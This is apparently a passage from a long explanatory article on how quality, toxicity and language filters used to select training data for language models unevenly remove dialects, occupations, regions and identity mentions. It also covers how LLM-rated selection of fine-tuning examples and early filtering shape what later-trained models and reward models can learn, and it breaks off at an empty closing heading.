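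An article's subject affects its score far more than location does. Among opinion pieces, an article entirely about Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food, and sports added about 25 points. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. A short profile of a graduating student received 0.001 on the filter's scale of 0 to 1, and a report on the football player Colin Kaepernick's Nike campaign received 0.99. The filter can favour some schools without detecting where their students live, because students in different places write about different things or in different styles.

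### Occupations and regions

In *AboutMe* (2024), Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues applied a similar idea to the wider web. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the creator, extracted details such as occupation and location from that page, and ran ten quality and language filters on another page from each site.

One test removed the 10% of pages that scored lowest on a filter modelled on GPT-3's, including 33% of the pages from home inspectors and 24% of those from realtors. When the test instead kept only the top 10%, 38% of pages from news correspondents and 37% from game developers remained. All five model-based quality filters tested also gave slightly lower scores to pages from people in less prestigious occupations.

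Much of the difference in how often filters remove each group's writing comes from topic. The filters' reference sets contain plenty of news and few pages about inspecting roofs. The difference still matters to a home inspector who asks a language model for help, because the filter has removed more of the text that uses the job's vocabulary.

Topic, rather than dialect, may also explain why the two Wikipedia filters were exceptions in the test by Deas and colleagues. A classifier trained on Wikipedia gave high scores to websites about music, and the documents that the dialect detector labels as AAE often name musicians.

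Language filters have the largest effect on which regions' pages are removed. CLD2, a language identifier used for an earlier corpus called The Pile, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the difference comes from topic, since 29% of the Eastern Asian websites were in a cluster about equipment and product quality. But after Lucy and colleagues adjusted for topic and length, Asia still had the lowest scores from all four language filters.

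Lucy and colleagues found two reasons: the filters sometimes misclassify English text that contains foreign names, and some pages do mix English with another language. They had also limited their data to pages that fastText rated as more than 50% likely to be English, so they couldn't count pages that scored lower. They found no significant relationship between a country's scores and the size of its economy.

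### The 2026 audit of identity mentions

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) compared pretraining filters with guard models. They took sentences from 102,727 Common Crawl documents and found mentions of gender and origin by matching names and terms to Wikidata. They tested three guard models and four filters: the Shutterstock and Hatebase word lists, Dolma's toxicity classifier, and HateBERT, a model trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. The table compares sentences that mention transgender people with those about cisgender people, whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth.

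| System | Cisgender mentions flagged | Transgender mentions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Stranisci and colleagues conclude that all the filters and guard models over-flag marginalised groups, including transgender people. Their figures support this for the three guard models but for only one of the four filters. Hatebase and Dolma flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones. The researchers attribute the Hatebase result to its vocabulary, which doesn't include slurs aimed at transgender people.

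The percentages are also much higher than they would be on ordinary web text, because the audit reports them for sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. (That can't be quite right for these four filters, because their rates for cisgender mentions add up to only 77%, when they should total at least 100%.) In Stranisci and Hardmeier's earlier test, the Shutterstock list removed only 2 to 4% of mentions. Starting from flagged sentences can also distort a comparison between groups. Suppose that filters flag 10 of 1,000 sentences about one group, eight of them because of the Shutterstock list, and 100 of 1,000 about another, 50 because of that list. The list's rate among flagged sentences is 80% for the first group and 50% for the second, but it removes about six times as many sentences about the second.

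The Shutterstock list flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central America, and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, the highest rates in the results. Such high rates from both filters suggest that many of these sentences came from one kind of page. Pornography is a likely candidate, because the Shutterstock list mainly contains sexual terms.

Two linguistics students also read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence about how doctors scrape a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier had flagged as toxic.

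These percentages aren't general error rates. Stranisci and colleagues chose many sentences because the systems disagreed on them, and the two students disagreed on 15% of their decisions. The students also weighed the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, so they could think a sentence toxic and still vote to keep it. The result shows that the students wanted a different filtering policy, but it doesn't show that the filters misapplied their own criteria.

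### Three explanations for unequal removal

A filter can remove some groups' text more often than others' for three reasons. The classifier can make mistakes that aren't in its training labels, the labels can fail to match the criterion, or the criterion itself can favour some people's speech even when applied correctly.

A hypothetical example shows how to separate the effects of the written criterion, the labellers and the classifier. Careful readers who know both dialects apply the criterion for "toxic" to 1,000 posts in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 in white-aligned English. Ordinary labellers apply the same criterion to the same posts, and a classifier learns from their labels.

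| Who judges | AAE posts called toxic | White-aligned posts called toxic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful readers | 120 | 100 | 20 |
| Labellers | 250 | 110 | 140 |
| Classifier | 300 | 120 | 180 |

The classifier's gap is 180 posts. A gap of 20 remains when careful readers apply the criterion, the labels add 120, and the classifier adds 40. Mistakes can cancel out in the totals, so a real check would also compare the judgements post by post.

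Sap and colleagues measured their classifier's false positives against the crowdworkers' labels, so the gap between 46.3% and 9.0% includes errors that the classifier added. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) points out that a classifier can learn and exaggerate a link between AAE and abuse even from perfect labels. Xu and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words associated with those groups often appear in correctly labelled toxic text. Language identification can fail even though it uses no toxicity labels. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) cites evidence that common tools mistake AAE for a foreign language more often than they do other English.

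The experiment in which annotators learned a tweet's dialect is the best evidence for biased labels. C4's word list is the clearest case of a biased criterion, because removing every page that contains a listed word requires no judgement that could be mistaken. GPT-3's filter is also mostly a case of a biased criterion. Gururangan and colleagues' version of its classifier identified reference-set text with an F1 of 90.4%, so its higher scores for election news than for student profiles seem to come from the reference set and not from poor training.

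### Matching the remedy to the cause

Relabelling helps when the labels are wrong, but it doesn't change what a word list removes. Developers can tell annotators about the dialect, recruit people who know it, or correct the labels afterwards. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) describes a rule from Zhou and colleagues that treats an AAE text as non-toxic if its counterpart in white-aligned English is non-toxic. The survey also warns that telling annotators about dialect or race can sometimes strengthen their prejudices.

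Separate cut-offs for each dialect can help when the classifier makes a consistent error. If it scores every post in African American English (AAE) 0.2 too high, a cut-off of 0.7 for AAE and 0.5 for other posts would treat the two alike. But if it gives harmless and abusive AAE posts similar scores, no cut-off will separate them, and the classifier needs retraining. This can happen with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) cites a test in which four hate-speech detectors passed only 18 to 40% of harmless sentences containing reclaimed slurs.

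Sabadin and colleagues also warn that a more lenient cut-off for a dialect protects its speakers less, because it lets through more abuse written in that dialect. To use such cut-offs on a pretraining corpus, developers would first need to know the dialect of every page. The detector that Deas and colleagues used was wrong about most of the pages that their readers checked, so the lenient cut-off would mostly apply to lists of search terms and rap artists.

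If a filter removes a dialect because of the filter's criterion, developers have to change that criterion. FineWeb-Edu's classifier, for example, could apply its prompt perfectly and still reject nearly all everyday African American English (AAE), because a chat between friends doesn't teach school subjects. It would reject most everyday white-aligned English for the same reason, but White Mainstream English would still enter the corpus through textbooks and encyclopedias. Developers could drop a word list, add informal writing to a reference set, or reserve part of the corpus for conversation and choose those pages by a different standard.

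Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of African American English (AAE) in choosing sources. They also cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that write in White Mainstream English. A developer might therefore include AAE in training data so that a model understands it, without wanting the model to imitate it.

### Whether a fair criterion can remove groups unequally

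Unequal removal doesn't prove that a filter is unfair. If 10% of one group's pages and 5% of another's are spam, a perfect spam filter removes twice as large a share of the first group's pages without removing any good pages. For this reason, Sap and colleagues compared false positives, the harmless posts that a classifier flags. Their first classifier flagged harmless AAE tweets five times as often as harmless white-aligned ones.

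The reply does weaken some of the other evidence. In a large collection of tweets without toxicity labels, Sap and colleagues' classifiers flagged AAE tweets as offensive or abusive about twice as often as white-aligned tweets. This shows bias only if tweets in both dialects are equally toxic on average, which the researchers say they assumed and did not test. The counts of AAE documents in different corpora have a similar limitation, because AAE pages may differ from other pages in genre and subject.

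Comparing sentences that mean the same thing in different dialects avoids this assumption, because a filter for toxic content should score them alike. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95%, although AAE speakers understand the second as an equally harmless way to say the first. A filter that scores many such pairs differently can't be defended by pointing to differences in what the groups write about. That defence would be reasonable for a filter that scores the pairs alike but still removes more of one group's pages.

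To judge whether the criterion is a good one, developers need to compare it with their stated purpose for filtering, because matched pairs can't settle that question. If GPT-3's filter was meant to find reliable or well-written text, it did poorly in the tests by Gururangan and colleagues. It gave similar scores to news sites with good and bad records for accuracy. Its scores for English essays had a correlation of only 0.12 with examiners' marks, and depended far more on the essay question than on the mark. Its preference for some schools' newspapers is therefore hard to justify as a side effect of choosing accurate or skilful writing.

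FineWeb-Edu's filter is easier to defend because it clearly improves benchmark scores, but Deas and colleagues argue that those benchmarks are unlikely to contain AAE. A model could become much worse at understanding the dialect without scoring lower on MMLU, so developers who choose their filtering criterion by such benchmarks would have no reason to change it. If the benchmarks included a test of AAE comprehension, developers could detect that loss before setting the cut-off.

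## Choosing fine-tuning examples by score

Developers use the same procedure for fine-tuning, where the documents are questions paired with answers. A language model rates each pair for "accuracy", "helpfulness" or "quality", and developers train only on pairs that reach a cut-off. The sets are often small enough for the labeller to rate every pair, so many of these filters have no student classifier.

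Each choice of example matters more in fine-tuning than in pretraining. A web page about tides is one of billions, whereas a fine-tuning example shows the model how to answer a question about tides. Some early experiments made 15 passes over only 1,000 examples. *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025) reports that practical sets range from 300,000 examples to several million. One example matters less in a set of that size, but a labeller's consistent preference for one kind of answer still affects the whole set.

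### AlpaGasus and the word "accuracy"

The best-known early case is *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which filtered Alpaca, a Stanford dataset of 52,002 instructions with answers written by an OpenAI model. Some answers were wrong or empty. The researchers had ChatGPT rate every example from 0 to 5. Their prompt had a blank for the quality to be rated, which they filled with "accuracy" and didn't define further. After looking at the spread of scores, they chose a cut-off of 4.5, which left 9,229 examples (17.7%).

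GPT-4 rated a model fine-tuned on those examples above one fine-tuned on all of Alpaca. Three people compared the larger versions of the two models on 160 prompts and preferred the one trained on the selected examples 63 times and the other 33 times, with 64 ties. Training on 9,000 random examples gave worse results than training on the selected ones. But the larger model trained on the full dataset scored higher on MMLU, with 47.9 against 46.1.

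The wording and the cut-off both affected the results. A cut-off of 4 left about 39,000 examples, and the model trained on them performed about as well as the one trained on everything. When the researchers rated "helpfulness" instead, a model trained on only about 2,000 examples beat the one trained on the full dataset on three of four test sets.

ChatGPT applied "accuracy" loosely in the published ratings. In Dolly, a dataset written by people that Chen and colleagues also filtered, "George Washington" scored 5 as the name of the first American president, while a correct one-line definition of a bicameral legislature scored 4. ChatGPT's explanation called the definition accurate but asked for more information or examples. It was objecting to incompleteness, and a cut-off of 4.5 removes this correct answer.

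### What happened to code

Chen and colleagues counted 718 Alpaca examples that mention Python, Java, C++ or C#. The filter kept 85 of them, compared with about 127 if it had kept them at its overall rate. Coding examples therefore fell from 1.4% of the dataset to 0.9%.

On a test covering 29 skills, the smaller filtered model matched or beat the full-data model on 22 but had no advantage on the other seven, which included code generation. The researchers attribute this to the loss of coding examples. However, scores on HumanEval, the test of short Python functions, rose slightly, from 11.7 to 12.2 for the smaller model and from 15.7 to 15.9 for the larger one. The filter seems to have kept coding from improving along with other skills, but there is little sign that it made coding worse.

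Alpaca has one answer per instruction, so rejecting a poor answer also removes the instruction. A labeller that finds more faults in code will reduce the share of coding examples, even if the developers want more of them. One remedy, which *LASER* (2025) proposes, is to score each kind of task separately, with a scorer for code that mainly checks whether the answer is correct.

### The thousand longest answers

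*Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ratings select more useful examples than a crude rule, which was to keep the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers. The paper compared a model trained on those examples with one trained on the 1,000 top-rated examples and one trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had selected or written. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 both preferred the model trained on the longest answers.

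Language models often favour the longer of two answers, so the researchers checked for this bias. They forced the model trained on top-rated examples to write answers of similar length to those of the model trained on the longest answers, and it still lost. People who were told to ignore length preferred the model trained on the longest answers in 71% of 425 comparisons, but they were comparing it with the model trained on all of Alpaca, not the one trained on top-rated examples.

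Choosing the longest examples didn't always work better than choosing the top-rated ones. Mistral 7B scored 6.06 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, when fine-tuned on the top-rated examples, and 5.80 when fine-tuned on the longest. The top-rated examples also gave slightly better results on another benchmark when the researchers selected from Evol-Instruct, a dataset of more complex instructions.

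Most of the 1,000 longest answers had scored 3.5 for accuracy, so the AlpaGasus cut-off would have removed them. But in one comparison, the model trained on top-rated examples wrote answers about a quarter longer than the model trained on all of Alpaca, which suggests that the high ratings weren't simply for brevity. They may have gone to answers in which the labeller found nothing to criticise. If each sentence had an independent 5% chance of drawing a complaint, a one-sentence answer would have a 95% chance of drawing none, and a 20-sentence answer only 36% (0.95²⁰). A low rating for a long answer may be a fair judgement of accuracy, but it is a poor guide to whether the answer would help a model learn to explain things.

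Length does not define quality either. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) selected 10,000 fine-tuning examples from a pool of 300,000. Choosing the longest examples gave an average score of 50.4 on five benchmarks, compared with 57.4 for choosing at random. The longest examples did worse only on TyDi QA, a multilingual question-answering test, where they scored 23.0 against 61.1. On the other four tests they did slightly better, averaging 57.2 against 56.5. A model trained only on long answers probably writes too much when a test expects a few words.

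### Whether different labellers choose the same examples

Pang and colleagues had three models rate the same 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. GPT-4o mini used a fairly wide range of scores, while small Llama and Mistral models gave a large share of examples a 3. For each model's ratings, the researchers then corrected suspected errors and selected 1,000 examples, favouring unusual ones among those with equal scores.

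They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each selection. The average benchmark score was 54.8 with GPT-4o mini's ratings, 51.2 with Mistral's and 49.3 with Llama's. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the scores were 29.1, 14.3 and 4.4, respectively. All three sets were the same size, so a difference in strictness can't explain these results. But when they fine-tuned a Mistral model instead, the averages were almost equal, at 48.6 to 49.1. The choice of labeller can therefore matter much more for one model than for another.

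A scoring model's strictness also matters when developers use a fixed cut-off. *Bagpiper* (2026), on a model for audio tasks, describes a filter that keeps examples whose average score over five criteria is above 3. The filter kept 75% of the pool when a Qwen model did the scoring and all of it when an OpenAI model did. The developers chose Qwen because its scores separated the examples, but that doesn't show that it rejected the right ones. Its median score was 3.19, so raising the cut-off to 3.2 would have removed more than half the pool.

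*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) found more reassuring results for simpler judgements. Toxicity ratings agreed strongly across 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale, and pairs of combinations differed by an average of only 0.22 points on a seven-point scale. The largest difference was 1.08 points, which could still move many examples across a fixed cut-off.

Some labelling errors occur because the labeller lacks information. In one example from Pang and colleagues, the question was where a gunshot had injured Donald Trump in 2024. The labeller gave a 5 to the answer that he had not been shot, while a person gave it a 1. The labeller's training data probably ended before the shooting. The researchers' correction method looks for examples whose scores differ from those of similar texts, but they acknowledge that a true answer and a false one can differ by a single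 word.

### Measured biases of length and style

Several later studies measure what influences models that judge text. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases, including length, and finds that even strong models still show several of them. The biases also vary between models. Three of the four judges in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) favoured longer answers.

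Other selection methods can favour shorter text. Some developers use no rating prompt and keep the answers to which a model assigns the highest probability. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports that answers selected this way averaged about 9,800 tokens, compared with 15,400 for the rest. The paper attributes the gap to the length of individual reasoning steps, since longer answers otherwise tended to have higher average probabilities.

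Style can affect both the choice of examples and the grading of the trained model. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on clean answers with models fine-tuned on answers with deliberately added biases. On a set of hard science questions, a GPT judge gave the version trained on clean answers 5.64 and the version trained on biased answers 5.22. The paper is inconsistent about a second judge, JudgeLM, but according to one passage it scored the models trained on biased answers higher. If that passage is right, a developer relying on JudgeLM would have concluded that the biased answers were better training data.

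### Selection rules in 2026

Recent projects tend to replace the single word with several criteria. *OmniEdu* (2026), which presents a family of open models for teaching and learning, used GPT-5.6 Terra to score each example from 1 to 5 on criteria such as correctness, completeness and clarity. An example needed at least 3 on every applicable criterion and at least 4 on the critical ones, including correctness. This is stricter than a rule based on the average. An example with four 5s and a 1 for correctness would fail this filter but pass Bagpiper's, because its average is 4.2.

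*Agentic Instruction Data Selection* (2026) uses software to write new criteria for each run, and its labeller scores examples by comparing them with others in the same batch. The same answer could get a 4 in a weak batch and a 2 in a strong one, so a score has no fixed meaning outside its run.

*ZGCM-1* (2026), a paper on an open 7-billion-parameter model from Beijing, describes a rule that sorts examples into tiers by their combined scores. The developers first remove malformed examples. A model calibrated on human labels then rates the rest for educational value, logical soundness, coherent reasoning, factual consistency and safety. The developers prioritize high-scoring examples, put borderline ones through further checks, and discard the lowest-scoring.

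They also tested how strict to be, using a separate pool and six benchmarks.

| Benchmark | About 2.08 million examples, minimal filtering | About 1.145 million, strictest filtering |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 72.6 | 71.9 |
| MATH-500 | 74.1 | 75.4 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 58.5 | 68.6 |
| MMLU | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 73.8 | 67.6 |
| MBPP+ (Python) | 55.0 | 57.9 |
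| Average | 67.8 | 68.8 |

The developers conclude that quality matters more than volume, but the average rises only because of BBH. Without it, the strictest filter lowers the average from 69.6 to 68.9. The coding results are also mixed, since one coding score rose and the other fell.

Some developers don't rely on a model's ratings. Ettinger and colleagues checked Olmo 3's fine-tuning data for cut-off answers and, in areas such as mathematics and code, for accuracy. Each check removed at most about 1% of most datasets. *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes removing repetitive reasoning and using text patterns such as "our party" and "our values" to find nationalistic answers, though "our values" could also match a company's mission statement.

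### The case for small, judged sets

The main defence of rating is that smaller, filtered sets often train better models. AlpaGasus beat a random set of the same size, so its ratings contained some useful information. Support is stronger from tasks where the labeller can look for a definite failure. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) trained a model to use websites. The model completed 41.5% of 381 test tasks when trained on 2,322 attempts that a judge had marked successful, and 37.0% when trained on all 2,999 attempts.

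*3DCodeFactory* (2026) reports a similar gain for models that build 3D scenes with code. Models trained on filtered data scored 70.1 on one benchmark, against 63.9 for models trained on randomly sampled unfiltered data. The filter rejected 91.1% of the attempts that people judged defective, and people agreed that 87.2% of the attempts it rejected were defective. The filter and people agreed less often, 77.3% of the time, on which of two attempts was better.

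The evidence is weaker for general-purpose ratings. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) found that popular selection methods often failed to beat random choice consistently, and that selecting the data could cost more than training on all of it. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) reports similar results for methods that don't use an outside labeller, on pools of a million or more examples. In Pang and colleagues' tests, the AlpaGasus method averaged 58.1 to 58.7 depending on the labeller, only slightly above random choice (57.4) and the whole pool (57.7).

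Too much filtering can also make a model worse. The most heavily curated version of *IKS-Instruct* (2026), a dataset about Indian knowledge traditions, had 7,130 examples and produced a worse model than an earlier version with 13,882. The benefit of filtering depends on how bad the unfiltered answers are. In *CuratorKIT* (2026), filtering improved a measure of overlap with reference answers by 3.1% when a small model had written the training answers, but by only 0.5% when a larger model had.

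These results support using a labeller to remove failed answers more than using it to rank acceptable ones. AlpaGasus is a partial exception, because removing the worst quarter of Alpaca hardly helped and the clear gain came with the stricter cut-off. Still, training on the longest answers worked well, which shows that a good training set doesn't need to contain the examples a labeller rates highest.

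### Removing an answer before anyone compares it

Selecting examples differs from training a reward model, although a language model may supply the judgements for both. A reward model learns by comparing two or more answers to the same question, so the less popular answer stays in the data. Selection usually rates each answer alone and deletes those below the cut-off, so the fine-tuned model never learns from them.

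This can limit which answers people compare later. Suppose someone asks why neap tides are weak, and the filter has removed most long explanations like the harbour pilot's. If the fine-tuned model now writes such an explanation 1% of the time, the chance of at least one among eight sampled answers is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. If it had kept writing them 20% of the time, the chance would be 83%. People who prefer long explanations can't choose one when every answer they see is a single sentence.

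The loss may be reversible. The model may still be able to write long explanations because of its pretraining, and developers can ask for them in the prompt or add answers from other models to the comparisons. But they would first have to notice that the explanations were missing, which they couldn't do from the scores of the examples they kept.

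## Whether a filter's meaning survives later training

A filter on fine-tuning data can remove an answer before anyone compares it with another. A filter on pretraining data acts much earlier, on the text from which a model learns what words mean. Whoever chooses that filter's cut-off may therefore partly decide the meaning of "toxic" or "educational" before anyone trains a reward model to use those words.

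### An argument in four premises

1. A filter determines which text a model reads in pretraining.
2. The text a model reads shapes the distinctions it can draw.
3. Developers usually build reward models and judges from pretrained models.
4. Later training seldom corrects the distinctions that those models inherit.

If all four hold, by the time developers reward a model for avoiding "toxic" answers, an earlier filter has already limited what the reward model can classify as toxic.

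Suppose a toxicity filter removes most friendly insults, such as "you daft goat", along with the hostile ones. The remaining text contains little affectionate rudeness, so a reward model built on it may score a joke between friends as an attack. Developers who train a chatbot on those scores get a prim one, although none of them decided that friendly teasing is toxic.

The argument doesn't distinguish between two things a model might inherit from a filter. The model might inherit the filter's boundary, and treat text as toxic wherever the classifier would, or it might inherit only the gaps in the training data, and perform poorly on the kinds of text that were removed. It can't learn the boundary directly from an ordinary filter, because its training data includes neither the classifier's scores nor the rejected pages.

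### Text that gets past the filter

A filter usually judges whole documents, so a page that passes can still contain unwanted passages. GPT-2, for example, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, measured how much such passages matter. They tried to stop models from learning medicine, as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, using either a filter that dropped whole medical documents or one that blanked out only the medical tokens.

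The researchers defined "medical" by a multi-step procedure. They began with features inside Google's Gemma 2 model, each of which becomes active on certain kinds of text. One language model described the features and another judged which descriptions were medical, leaving 600 features. A token counted as medical if at least two of these features were unusually active on it, or if it stood next to a medical token and activated at least one. The researchers then trained a student classifier to reproduce these labels and used it to label the corpus.

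For each filtered model, Rathi and Radford estimated how much compute an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest models, it would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's training compute after document filtering, and about a seven-thousandth after token filtering. Although the document classifier had an F1 of 0.94, models trained on the pages it kept still learned far more medicine than models trained with the medical tokens removed. Developers normally filter whole documents, so the first premise is true of pages but much weaker for subjects.

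### Recognising toxicity after a toxicity filter

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues ran the classic experiment on the second premise in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different selections of text. For one series, they took C4 without its word-list filter, scored the documents with Perspective, and removed those above various cut-offs. They used "toxic" only for documents that trigger the classifier, whatever a human reader would think of them.

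They then tested whether each model could recognise toxic text and how often it produced it. For the recognition tests, they used three datasets with their own definitions of offensive or hateful language, and fine-tuned every model on labelled examples before testing it. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on all of C4.

| Documents kept | Share of C4 | Recognition | Toxic output |
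|---|---|---|---|
| Only those scoring above 0.06 | 92.2% | +1.4% | +15.6% |
| All | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Below 0.95 | 97.7% | −0.7% | 0 |
| Below 0.9 | 94.9% | −0.9% | −9.0% |
| Below 0.7 | 85.8% | −1.6% | −23.8% |
| Below 0.5 | 75.8% | −1.8% | −35.0% |
| Below 0.3 | 60.8% | −5.2% | −52.1% |

Filtering made models less toxic and also worse at recognising toxicity. The best recognition came from removing the *least* toxic documents.

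The loss of recognition is small except at the strictest cut-off. Longpre and colleagues report two sets of results for unfiltered C4 that differ by up to 1.9 points on a single test, so a change of a point or so could be noise. But the trend is steady and a similar one appears in a second corpus, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Training on less text can't fully explain it either, because a quality filter that removed more than half of C4 improved recognition by 1.8%.

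The strictest filter lowered scores on some tests much more than on others. On the last round of DynaHate, a set of examples designed to be hard for classifiers, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6. On ToxiGen, which consists largely of hatred expressed without slurs, it fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. One possible reason is that Perspective leaves polite hatred in the corpus, where the model can learn to spot it. But the datasets differ in other ways, and nobody checked whether the filtered models' mistakes matched Perspective's.

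The figures for toxic output are weaker evidence because Perspective both filtered the text and scored the results. The recognition tests don't have this problem.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

If filtering makes a model worse at recognising toxicity, adding toxic text might make the model easier to correct later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They kept the amount of text from C4 fixed and varied the number of posts from 4chan, an online forum notorious for abuse, from 0 to 25% of the corpus. They trained two models at each level, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

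They expected toxic text to help because of the way a model stores concepts. A model represents many features, such as "French" or "toxic", as directions in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features, so the directions have to overlap. If **v**ᵢ is the direction for feature *i*, with length 1, Li, Chen and colleagues define its entanglement as the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| for any other feature *j*. A value of 0 means that developers can change the feature without affecting any other, and 1 means that it shares its direction with another feature. With *N* features in *M* dimensions, the largest overlap must be at least

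√((*N* − *M*) / ((*N* − 1)*M*)).

In a toy model with 12 features and 4 dimensions, features that were rarer in the training data were more entangled with other features. A model that has read little toxic text might therefore represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for something else, and pushing the model away from toxicity would damage that other thing.

In the real models, researchers trained simple classifiers on internal activity to tell toxic from harmless text. The classifiers were more accurate in the model whose training data included 4chan, but only by about one percentage point on average.

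The differences after later training were much larger. The next table shows Perspective's scores (from 0 to 100) for continuations of ToxiGen prompts, written by models whose training data contained either no 4chan text or 10%. Steering means shifting the model's internal activity along the toxicity direction while it writes.

| Later treatment | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
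| A prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Before preference training, the model whose pretraining data included 4chan was more toxic than the clean model. Training both on the same preferences lowered the 4chan model's toxicity score by 22 points and the clean model's by less than 3, so the pretraining text made a large difference to how much preference training reduced toxicity. The clean model was then no longer the less toxic of the two, although it should have been if it had simply inherited a low-toxicity standard from its data.

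The experiment has limits as a test of filters. Few filters make a choice as stark as the one between C4 and 4chan, and the models with more 4chan were also trained on more text overall. Perspective again both defined toxicity and produced the final scores. Adding 4chan helped only up to a point, since steered models became more toxic again once it exceeded 10%. Strong steering also made the 4chan model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

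### Removing a subject and removing a tendency

Filtering has worked much better for dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, most of them from the DCLM corpus. They tried to keep the models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon, and tested this with harmless questions on related topics. They used Llama 3.3 to compile a list of technical terms from about 24,000 documents. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, which removed 8.4% of the pretraining documents. For part of the training data, a milder version sent such documents to a classifier instead.

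The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general benchmarks, but scored at chance on the biology questions when they couldn't see a list of possible answers. The researchers then fine-tuned them on up to 300 million tokens of the missing biology, in 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas a few hundred steps usually undo safeguards that developers add after pretraining. This is good evidence that later training doesn't easily restore specialised facts that a filter has removed.

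Results for toxicity look very different. O'Brien and colleagues cite experiments by Maini and colleagues in which models pretrained on text filtered for harmful content were sometimes easier to trick after safety training. They suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found only in a small set of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no special knowledge. They present this as speculation, though it fits the results so far.

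Rathi and Radford explain this in more detail. They trained their largest models to refuse medical questions while answering ordinary ones. The model that had never seen medical tokens refused about twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. The filtered model probably only had to learn to refuse questions containing unfamiliar words. That doesn't work for toxicity, because the words in a toxic comment also appear in harmless sentences, so a model has to judge how someone is using them.

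In support of this, they found that filtered models could tell medical from non-medical tokens almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A model can thus recognise a subject that was filtered from its training data but be poor at distinguishing topics within it. A reward model pretrained on the same filtered data might learn to mark down all medical answers, but would struggle to tell good ones from bad ones.

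The model trained with document filtering did worse, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones after the same refusal training. Its training data contained enough medicine to make the subject familiar, but perhaps not enough for the model to recognise it reliably.

### When a score becomes a tag

Developers can teach a model the classifier's boundary directly by keeping all the text and labelling it with the classifier's verdict. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, using 124-million-parameter models trained on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored each sentence with Detoxify, the open toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, and put a "good" or "bad" tag in front of it, depending on a cut-off. When they used the trained model, they began each prompt with the "good" tag.

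The average toxicity of the model's output, again measured by Detoxify, fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011. Dropping the worst documents also ranked first or second at reducing unwanted text in all three of the paper's tasks. But in two of them it reduced the model's general ability more than any other method did, while tagging reduced it only a little.

In this design, Detoxify's score defines what the tag means. If Detoxify marks a harmless sentence in African American English as toxic, the model learns that such sentences are "bad" and will avoid them when someone asks for "good" text. Tagging therefore preserves the model's knowledge of the dialect but also trains the model to avoid it, whereas a filter would only have left the sentence out.

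Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the timing of tagging matters. They trained some models normally on half or nine tenths of the data and used tags only for the rest. Tagging from the start gave less toxic output. In a similar test, models produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character when trained with tags throughout, and 0.0018 when trained with tags only in the second half. This is direct evidence that the same definition has more effect when developers apply it early. However, the models were tiny, and half the training data is far more than developers normally use for fine-tuning. The researchers also used the classifier as the reward model at every stage, instead of a separate model.

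### What reward models inherit

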